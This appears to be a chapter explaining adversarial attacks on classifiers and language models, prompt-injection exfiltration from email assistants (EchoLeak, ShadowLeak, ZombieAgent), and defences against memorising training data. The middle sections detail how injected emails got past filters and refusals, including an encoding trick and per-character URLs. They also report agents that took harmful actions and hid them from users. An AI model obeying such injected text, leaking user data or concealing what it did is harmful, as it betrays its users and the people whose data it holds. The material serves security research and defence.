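A program can't easily judge whether a person would still give the image the same label, so it checks the limit instead. If no pixel value changes by more than 3%, the cat still looks like a cat, so the label "dog" is plainly a mistake.

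### What changes when the input is text

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Thousands of values, each by a small step | Whole characters, words or tokens |
| What a person can notice | Often nothing | Any change, if they read the text |
| What the model produces | One label from a fixed list | Text of any kind, including tool calls |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | It depends on the attacker's aim |

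Pixel values are whole numbers too, but the steps between them are so small that the gradient still predicts the effect of a change well. Swapping one word for another is a much larger change, which is why the gradient ranked the wrong word first in the earlier hotel review example.

Success is also harder to define for attacks on text. A program can count how often a classifier labels a cat as a dog, but deciding whether text is harmful takes judgement, which researchers often leave to a second language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, warn that attackers may be able to fool this judge too. If a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, the defence can get a nearly perfect score without working well, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

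Data theft is easier to measure because Alice's card number either reached the attacker or it didn't. Success is similarly clear in an attack on an image classifier, but an attack on an email assistant has no natural equivalent of the limit on how much each pixel can change.

### What is a small change to a text?

Researchers have tried to create an equivalent by replacing words with synonyms. The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It needs only the classifier's scores, not its weights, and works as follows:

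1. The program deletes each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's score changes, which shows which words matter most.
2. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 others with similar vectors and keeps those that are the same part of speech.
3. It tries each one in the text and discards any that change the meaning of the passage too much, as measured by another model.
4. If a replacement changes the label, the program stops and keeps the one closest in meaning. Otherwise it keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence and moves to the next word.

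An attack by Jin and colleagues replaces words with synonyms. In one film review, it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the label changed from negative to positive. They tested the attack on BERT, a Google language model that they had fine-tuned to classify text.

| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
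| Long film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Business reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News articles by topic | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |

These numbers measure errors only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Jin and colleagues asked people to check 100 altered sentences from film reviews. The participants' labels matched those for the originals 92% of the time, and they rated the similarity between altered and original sentences at 0.91 out of 1 on average.

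In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) object that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. When the researchers instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler's texts scored an average of 3.28 out of 5, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler had turned one review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier then labelled the review negative, as many readers would. When the researchers tightened the checks on meaning to match people's judgements and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

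The replacement words themselves support the objection. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 swaps by another attack, which takes its synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense. For instance, "urge" can replace "recommend" in travel advice, but not in "I highly recommend it".

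People also notice many of the changes. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a survey in which 378 participants assessed over 3,000 original and altered texts. They recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

Some tiny changes do fool classifiers. In one example from Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" switched a negative review's label to positive. But most of the high success rates depended on larger changes in meaning. The number of altered words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, and changing one digit of Alice's card number makes it a different number, but a good paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning.

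### When the attacker writes the whole email

An attacker needs to keep changes small when the original text has to keep its meaning. A spammer, for example, wants a message to pass a filter and still sell the product. Image attacks are limited in a similar way, because if the attacker replaced a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier would be right to answer "dog."

A stranger who emails Bob has no original text to preserve. If the email makes Bob's assistant send Alice's card number to an outsider, the attack has succeeded, however long the email is. Rando and colleagues make the same point about jailbreaks. The developer wants the model never to produce certain outputs, whatever the input, so there is no reason to limit how far the input may differ from some starting text.

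The attacker may still want to avoid suspicion. Morris and colleagues treat this as a separate condition that depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. In Bob's inbox, a string of nonsense tokens would look suspicious if he read it, but a plausible request for a booking confirmation would not. Avoiding suspicion here depends much more on whether the message suits its surroundings than on how many words the attacker changed.

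Attackers can also have more power over a language model than research on image attacks usually assumes. Anyone with a copy of an open model can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests and then ask it for harmful text. Fine-tuning an image classifier to give wrong answers would prove nothing, because anyone can do that. The difference matters less for Alice, since an attacker can't fine-tune the model that runs Bob's assistant by sending him an email.

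### Why the search is harder in text

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of search on language models. They first tested two automated text attacks that predated Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Each attack searched for 30 tokens that, when inserted into a conversation, would make the model write a toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output, the better attack succeeded in at most 8% of cases.

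The attacks may have failed against Vicuna because it was hard to attack or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built tests with known solutions. They tried up to a million token sequences on GPT-2 and recorded those that made it produce a very unlikely next token. They then checked whether the attacks could find any sequence with the same effect. The better attack solved only 11.1% of the tests, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because it missed most of the solutions known to exist, its failure against Vicuna was not evidence that Vicuna was safe.

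The results were different when the researchers attacked models that accept images as well as text. They started with random pixels and adjusted them to make the model begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time within 500 steps on all three open systems they tested.

A successful image attack doesn't prove that a text with the same effect exists, because an image can produce internal vectors that match no token. Carlini and colleagues still conjectured that better text attacks would work on chatbots, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient did later the same year. But searching for such a text takes far more computation, because the search has to test hundreds of altered texts at each step, whereas an image attack can use a single gradient to improve every pixel at once.

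The difference also affects who finds the best attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues write that programs needing little computing power break defences for image classifiers far more reliably than any person could, since nobody can work out which way to move each of 10,000 values in a photograph. Against language models, experts routinely succeed where programs fail. Nasr and colleagues see image classifiers as the exception, because elsewhere in computer security people use software tools but usually come up with new attacks themselves.

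A person attacking a language model can use what they know about persuasion. In one successful attack from the same study, the hostile text posed as an access check that the assistant had to complete before doing the user's task. Rando and colleagues give role-play and gradual pressure over several messages as other tactics that are hard to turn into a formula for a program to optimise.

The contest in the previous section supports this claim for people as a group, but not for every individual. The automated search could also try persuasion, because a language model wrote its attacks, and it found this access-check text. The gap between people and programs is likely to narrow as the models that write attacks improve.

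### Pictures as a way into a language model

If a language model also accepts images, an attacker can make the fine adjustments to its input that text doesn't allow. In the common design, one part of the model converts the image into vectors, and the language part processes these alongside the vectors for the user's words. An attacker with the model's weights can follow the gradient through both parts back to the pixels.

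Attackers don't have the weights of most commercial assistants, so they would have to build an attack image on an open model and hope it also works on the assistant. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open models. An image optimised against one model always worked on that model but had little or no effect on others, even those that shared its vision or language component. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

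The exceptions were near-copies of the attacked model. On a version that differed only in having some extra training data, the picture raised the harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. A picture built on eight very similar models did almost as well on most of the versions left out of the group.

This was surprising because altered photographs often fool several image classifiers, and hostile suffixes often work on several chatbots. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on where the change enters the model. Suppose a model computes an internal vector v from its input and gives the score w · v, where w is a vector of weights. A second model rotates v and w in the same way, so it gives the same score for every input.

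An altered input then affects both models equally. But if the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal vector, the first model's score shifts by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation between the models. If the rotation is random and the vectors have 4,096 numbers, the change that works best on the first model has, on average, only about 1% as much effect on the second, and is as likely to push the second model's score in the wrong direction as in the right one.

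Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like a change to a model's internal vectors, because each model learns its own way of converting images into vectors for its language component. Text, by contrast, is an input that all the models share. In their tests, text suffixes built on two models that accept images worked on up to 100% of requests to some other models, but on none to others.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that pictures can transfer after all. The team built a single picture using one open model with 7 billion weights. During the search, their software repeatedly rotated, resized and moved the picture, and penalised patterns that depended on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewarded replies close in meaning to the wanted one, whereas earlier attacks had demanded exact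 words. The resulting picture contained shapes resembling letters, which many models learn to recognise.

| Models and test | Success with no attack | Success with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Five other open models, SafeBench requests | 41% | 71% |
| Five other open models, AdvBench requests | 6% | 52% |
| Three small commercial models, mixed requests | 20% | 32% |

Some of this increase came from the wording that accompanied the picture. On four of the open models, the wording alone succeeded on about a quarter of the AdvBench requests, while the wording and picture together succeeded on 58%. The commercial models were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and no longer current. Larger models also tended to resist the picture better. The result shows that such pictures can transfer, but it is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

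An attacker may not need optimised pixels. Cui and colleagues compared their picture with FigStep, an older method in which the picture shows an unfinished list for the model to complete. FigStep needs a new picture for each request, but it succeeded 67% of the time on the same five open models and SafeBench requests.

### Why a limit on each pixel helps defenders

Once researchers have fixed the permitted changes, they can train a model against them. In adversarial training, the software attacks the model during training and teaches it the right label for the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the original and altered images equal weight:

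training loss = ½ × loss on the original image + ½ × loss on the altered image

This reduced the error of their handwritten-digit network on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random changes of the same size to the training images hardly helped, leaving the error at 86.2% or more. These figures cover only the single-step attack, so they don't show how the network would do against a stronger one.

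A fixed limit also makes it possible to prove that no attack within the limit will work on a given image. In the cat example, moving 10,000 values by up to 8 steps can change the score by at most 800. A photograph that scores 900 will therefore remain a "cat" under every permitted change, including those nobody has tried. Researchers call this guarantee a certified bound. It is harder to calculate for a deep network, but it is defined just as precisely.

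Even so, image classifiers remain far from secure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models by their results against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model in each of two categories. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains ordinary photographs in a thousand classes.

| Images | Limit per value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
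|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

After more than a decade of work, the most robust CIFAR-10 model still gets a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack. On unaltered pictures, it makes over ten times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model, partly because the two models differ in design. When Bunzel compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design, the adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

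Researchers can obtain certified bounds for text if they limit how much an attacker can change a message. Morris and colleagues cite work that makes models robust to every change of up to a certain number of characters. But a guarantee about every message within ten character edits of a genuine one doesn't cover a message that the attacker writes from scratch. Adversarial training has a similar problem because it depends on finding many strong attacks automatically, and for text, developers mostly have to use attacks that are already known.

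Rando and colleagues conclude that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers, where researchers haven't solved them either. Evaluation is harder partly because researchers must also check that a defence leaves the model useful, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe. No single test can measure all the tasks that people use a chatbot for. Companies also update commercial models without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat a test on the same system.

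Rando and colleagues discuss several good replies to this pessimism. One is that the limit on each pixel was always artificial, so the field may look less successful now because it has taken on the real problem. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones. The 2026 contest on indirect prompt injection fits both views, since attacks on the best model rarely succeeded but no model withstood every attack.

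A third reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a classifier has to recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, whereas a chatbot only has to always avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. For private email, the argument fails for a simpler reason, since no output is always wrong. Bob's assistant has to give the hotel Alice's card number when Bob asks it to complete the booking, but must not give the number to a stranger who asks for it by email.

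## How can one email make an assistant send out private data?

An email can make an assistant send out private data if the assistant opens it, follows the instructions in it and has some way to pass data to the sender. In 2025, security researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT leak private data, and both companies fixed the flaws. By October 2026, criminals were hiding instructions for AI assistants in ordinary phishing emails, but there is little public evidence that these emails have led to thefts.

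### The five steps of an attack

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating indirect prompt injection in 2023, when hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its own rules. Against an email assistant, the attack works only if five things happen in order. Suppose a stranger wants Alice's card number, which is in an old message in Bob's mailbox.

1. The stranger's email reaches Bob's inbox. It needs no attachment or malicious software, so a conventional filter has little to detect.
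2. The assistant retrieves the email. This usually happens because Bob has asked for something, such as a summary of the day's messages.
3. The model treats the email's text as an instruction, as if Bob had written it.
4. The assistant gathers the private data. Alice's message may already be in the context, or the model may have to search the mailbox for it.
5. The data leaves for a place the stranger can read.

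The last step can happen in several ways. An assistant with permission to send email can forward Alice's message or put the digits in a reply. If it can open web pages, it can request an address that contains the digits, and the server there will record them. An assistant that can do neither may still be able to put a link or an image in its answer. Bob would have to click the link, but his browser may load the image automatically, as in the attack on LeChat.

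The chance that an email succeeds is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose 90% of such emails reach the inbox, the assistant retrieves 20% of those, the model follows the instructions in 2% of the retrieved emails, and it then finds and delivers the number in half of those cases. These invented figures give 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0018, or about one email in 560. Reducing any one of these chances to zero stops the attack. Tests of AI models often start at the third step, with the hostile text already in the context, so their success rates can be much higher than the share of emails that would succeed.

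### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak what it had read. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711.

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the data had to leave through its answer. Microsoft had set up several safeguards against this, and Reddy and Gujral explain how the attack got past each one:

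- A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection. The hostile email read like a routine business request to a human colleague, so the classifier missed it.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
- The browser would load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched material from other sites on request, so the attackers routed their image request through it.

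Suppose Bob had asked Copilot for his hotel details. He might have received a normal answer with what looked like a broken image. By then, his browser would have requested an image address containing Alice's sixteen digits, and the attacker's server would have recorded them, without Bob clicking on anything. Copilot wouldn't have mentioned the stranger's email, because the email contained an instruction not to.

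Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June, saying it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the unusual type of link from outside content.

EchoLeak has been called the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in real use. The attack on LeChat came earlier, but its hostile text was in the user's own message.

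### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that gathers material and writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail. In *ShadowLeak*, Radware, which sells security products, describes how one email could make Deep Research send private data to an outside server. In the demonstration, the user asked it to research the day's emails about a new employee. It read the attacker's email along with a genuine one from human resources, and sent out the employee's name and address.

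EchoLeak's image request came from the user's browser, but ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers. An employer's security software monitors the employer's computers and network, so it could not have detected ShadowLeak sending the data out. The user saw nothing unusual either. Radware also found no limit on which addresses the agent could open, whereas ChatGPT displayed images only from certain addresses.

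The attack took several attempts to develop. Deep Research refused a plain request to send personal data, and refused again when the email presented it as the user's own. The researchers then found that persuading the model was easier than getting its browsing tool to open a suspicious address. They succeeded by telling the agent to encode the data before sending it, supposedly for security. The software that made the web request then received only what looked like a meaningless string. Radware reports that this worked in every test but doesn't say how many it ran.

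Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI's defence was to make ChatGPT open web addresses exactly as written, so it could no longer add private data to the end of them.

ZombieAgent got around this rule. The attacker's email supplied many complete web addresses, each standing for one character, and told ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the private data. ChatGPT followed the rule because it never altered an address, but the attacker could still read the data from the order of the requests. With ten addresses, one for each digit, sixteen requests are enough to send any sixteen-digit card number.

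The same research found two ways to extend the attack. The first used ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about the user between conversations. If a user shared a hostile file with ChatGPT, the file could save an instruction in memory for ChatGPT to read and obey the attacker's email before every later answer. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking the use of memory after ChatGPT opened a connected app in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and then open an app. The second collected email addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the hostile email to each of them.

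Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, about seven weeks after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak. Bugcrowd, the service that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reported that Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. Radware did not explain how the December fix works.

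| Attack | Data within reach | How the data left | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Emails and files that the Copilot user could open | An image request from the user's browser | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | The Gmail account connected to Deep Research | A web request from OpenAI's servers | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | Connected mailboxes and files, past chats and stored memories | A series of requests to ready-made addresses | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |

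The ShadowLeak fix blocked one way to send data out, but the model could still mistake an email for an instruction. Other researchers, or criminals, could still look for another way to get the data out. *ShadowLeak* also warns that the attack would work through any connected source of text, including calendar invitations and shared documents.

Deleting Alice's message would protect her number, but other data could still be at risk. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes an attack in which hidden instructions make the assistant persuade the user to hand over new information. Bob might refuse to give a stranger his card number but type it in when his assistant asks for it to complete a booking.

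### What criminals have tried

Most of the hostile instructions that security companies have found in real emails seem to target security software. Some email filters use a language model to judge whether a message is dangerous, and an attacker can hide text in the message for the model to read. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from 6 September 2025 that was disguised as a Booking.com invoice. It contained a hidden instruction for the model to classify the message as benign.

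In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts of this kind made up almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in real attacks. Other attackers hide long stretches of dull text, hoping the filter's model will overlook the dangerous part. Luke Wescott, an engineer at Sublime, told IT Brew that the attackers were "seeing what they can get away with". Such text may help a phishing email reach Bob, but it doesn't make his assistant send anything out.

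Counts of emails with hidden text can also greatly overstate the threat to AI assistants, because ordinary phishing emails use hidden text too. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, found phishers using invisible characters, a technique known from prompt injection, to break up words that email filters look for. The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026) reports that Microsoft's detections of these phishing emails jumped from about 21,000 on 8 February to over 1.3 million the next day.

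In October 2026, two security companies described emails that targeted assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The visible part of the email was meant to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment, while hidden instructions could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. In another Barracuda example, an invoice email told the assistant to add a false task to its summary, asking the user to change a supplier's payment details.

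Both emails used the assistant to trick its user into handing over a password or money. Barracuda says hidden instructions could also make an assistant leak data, but it doesn't report a case of this or say how widespread the campaign was.

Sublime observed the second campaign on 22 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the attackers sent fake invoices for about $88,000 to companies' financial controllers, along with forged earlier messages to make the request look familiar. The emails also contained invisible instructions for assistants that summarise or act on email. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls such instructions "direct" prompt injection and uses "indirect" for text that misleads security filters. Researchers generally call both indirect, so their figures and Sublime's may not be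 comparable.

These reports show that criminals have tried the technique, but a hostile email in an inbox is only the first of the five steps. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates controlled experiments from confirmed incidents and warns that evidence for each step of an attack does not show that anyone has carried out the whole attack. In EchoLeak and Radware's attacks, researchers completed all five steps on real products. Criminals sent the October emails, but the published accounts don't establish that any assistant followed the instructions in them.

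In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* reported only a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims. The true number could be higher, because a theft like ShadowLeak leaves nothing for the victim or their employer to notice. But nobody has published good evidence that criminals regularly steal data through email assistants.

### The Gray Swan competition

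Competitions measure more directly how often models obey hostile text. In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran the large indirect prompt injection contest mentioned earlier, together with AI laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and UK and US government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues count 8,648 successful attacks in roughly 272,000 attempts.

The contest had 41 scenarios, including email, coding and website use. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

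In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if software confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply to the user didn't give the attack away. The second check lowered the success rates considerably. The results also differ when counted by scenario instead of by attempt.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
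| Attempts in which the agent took the action and concealed it | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the action | About 2% | About 16% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

The 2% follows from the finding that only 23.7% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions also passed the second check. The second row matters more than the first to someone who wants Alice's card number. If the assistant sends the number and then tells Bob what it did, Bob can warn Alice to cancel her card, but the thief already has the number.

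The overall rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try out a text, see how the agent responded and decide whether to submit it for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts and in 12.8% of the 67,634 they submitted, a rate four times as high.

### What a 0.5% success rate means

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

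chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next. The competition's results allow a rough test of this. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly across the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

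This changes what the 63% means. If attacks were impossible in the other 24 scenarios and participants spread their attempts evenly, the success rate in the 13 vulnerable scenarios would be about 1.4%. At that rate, 200 attempts against one vulnerable scenario would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Against a scenario picked at random from all 37, the chance would be about 33%. Bob's risk depends heavily on whether his assistant and the way he uses it resemble one of the vulnerable cases.

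Attempts with the same wording also tend to have similar results. Sending a failed email 200 times is likely to achieve less than sending 200 different ones, and an email that has worked once often works again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

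Some attack texts worked almost anywhere with only small changes. One template, which told the model it was in a simulation, produced 63 successful attacks, all by one participant, across 21 scenarios and nine models. The average success rate covers both skilled attackers like this one and beginners. Criminals who copy a skilled attacker's working template could do far better than 0.5% until developers learn to block it.

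On the other hand, the participants knew much more than a stranger who emails Bob. They could read the conversation, knew which action to trigger, and could see which tools the agent had used and how it responded to each attempt. A real attacker may not know which assistant Bob uses, what he will ask it or where Alice's number is. If no data arrives, the attacker can't tell whether the spam filter caught the email, the assistant never opened it or the model ignored it.

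Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. Attackers outside the contest can spread an attack over several emails, which the contest didn't allow. They can also send the same email to thousands of people, so even a very low success rate could produce some victims.

### Results for newer models

Newer models often resist known attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model somewhat, because participants had developed some of the attacks against the older one.

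Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection's report on its open model Beam. The report also gives results from Reflection's own tests, in which it planted a message in material such as an email. The message was written to look as if it came from the user, and it contained a harmful request, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. The table shows how often five open models complied when they had no added defence.

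| Model | First test, 949 attempts | Second test, 560 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

The true success rate of the attack could be above zero even though none of the 949 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true rate of 0.3% would still have about a 6% chance of producing this result. More importantly, every attempt used the same message template, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who changes the wording after each failed attempt.

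Gray Swan tested Beam against that kind of attacker, using an automated system called Shade. The test used 85 realistic sessions with coding and personal agents and allowed Shade up to 200 attempts at each. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade found a successful attack in most sessions. Gray Swan had trained Shade to attack Claude models, so an attacker trained against Beam might succeed more often.

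## What keeps a model from learning and repeating private data?

Differentially private training has worked best in tests. It limits how much any one training record can change a model, and it has cut the leaks described in earlier sections to zero or nearly zero, but it makes the model less accurate. Removing secrets and duplicate text before training reduces accuracy less but misses some secrets. These measures protect only what a model learns in training, so they don't stop an assistant from leaking a card number it reads in the mailbox.

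### Removing secrets from the training data

A scrubber is a program that searches training text for personal data and deletes it or replaces it with a placeholder. Card numbers are among the easiest data to find because they have a standard length and a check digit. A scrubber could still miss Alice's number if she wrote the digits as words or split them between two messages.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues recommend scrubbing at every opportunity but don't consider it sufficient, because no list of patterns covers every format and typing error. They also tried to find secrets automatically by training two models on separate parts of the data and removing the sentences on which the models' predictions disagreed. This method missed some secrets and is unreliable when both parts contain the same secret.

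Names and private remarks are harder to find than card numbers. Lukas and colleagues cite a test on medical records in which software recognised 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. Downey and colleagues planted 50 sensitive sentences in training data, and scrubbing protected the endings of only two, which the software had recognised as dates or times. Most of the others, such as one about a deal with another chip manufacturer to fix prices, contained nothing for it to recognise.

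A developer can also replace each identifier with a code computed with a secret key, so that the same identifier always gets the same code. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, tested this on computer security records with 20 planted identifiers, such as network addresses. The codes reduced the exposure of the original identifiers by 40% to 61%, and the models showed no sign of memorising the codes. But Lukas and colleagues warn that consistent codes preserve the links between messages, so an attacker may be able to identify a person by combining clues from several messages.

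### Removing duplicates

Deduplication software keeps a single copy of any text that occurs more than once. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repetition affects what models reveal. They planted email addresses and phone numbers between one and 50 times in fine-tuning data, then gave each model the text that came before the secret. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B revealed at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times, but fewer than half of those that appeared five times. Gemma-3-1B revealed at least half only when the secrets appeared 50 times.

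Downey and colleagues describe deduplication as surprisingly effective but imperfect, since models can memorise text that appears only a few times. Simple software also misses copies that aren't identical. Alice's number, for example, would have different text around it in her message, in Bob's reply and in the email he forwards to the hotel. When planting their sentences, the researchers made the copies harder to remove by adding a random word and punctuation mark to each training example. Removing duplicate documents doesn't help when a single document repeats a secret, like the 87-character string that GPT-2 memorised.

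### Standard remedies for overtraining

Carlini and colleagues tested three common techniques on their small model of financial news, and none prevented extraction.

- Weight decay penalises large weights. On a small sample of the news, it reduced overtraining but had no effect on the canary's exposure.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. The researchers trained ten models at each of several rates, from 0% to 90%, and found no significant reduction in memorisation.
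- Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. Allowing each weight only 256 possible values cut the model to about 0.6 megabytes, well below the 1.7 megabytes of the compressed training text. The canary still ranked first.

Downey and colleagues found an exception when they made weight decay 20 times as strong as the setting that gave the best predictions. When each of the 50 planted sentences appeared in 64 training examples, the largest model they trained from scratch completed 29 of them without strong weight decay and none with it. Its accuracy on unseen text fell from 26.5% to 25.0%. But when each sentence appeared in 256 examples, the model still completed 47 with strong weight decay. Strong weight decay also didn't help with a pretrained model, possibly because it pulls weights towards zero and a pretrained model's weights don't start there.

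Stopping training early only partly protected private data in a model that suggests replies. When Jayaraman and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data instead of ten, their attack recovered 3 email addresses instead of 22, and about one address-and-password pair instead of 17. It still recovered 22 passwords, compared with 37 after ten passes.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy compares what could happen if a record were in the training data with what could happen if it were not. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, A the training procedure, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such choice:

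Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, S could be the set of all models that complete "my card number is" with Alice's digits. The formula then limits how much more likely training is to produce such a model when her email is in the data. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stricter limit. At ε = 1, the email can multiply the probability by at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance δ (delta).

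For a card number, the allowance δ can matter more than ε. Suppose a model trained without Alice's email has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing her card number. Training on the email with ε = 1 lets that chance rise to 2.7 in a billion. Jayaraman and colleagues set δ to five in a million, which allows a further increase of 5,000 in a billion.

The usual method is called differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training software does the following:

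1. It picks a random batch of records, such as emails.
2. It calculates the gradient for each email separately, which shows how that email would change the weights.
3. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
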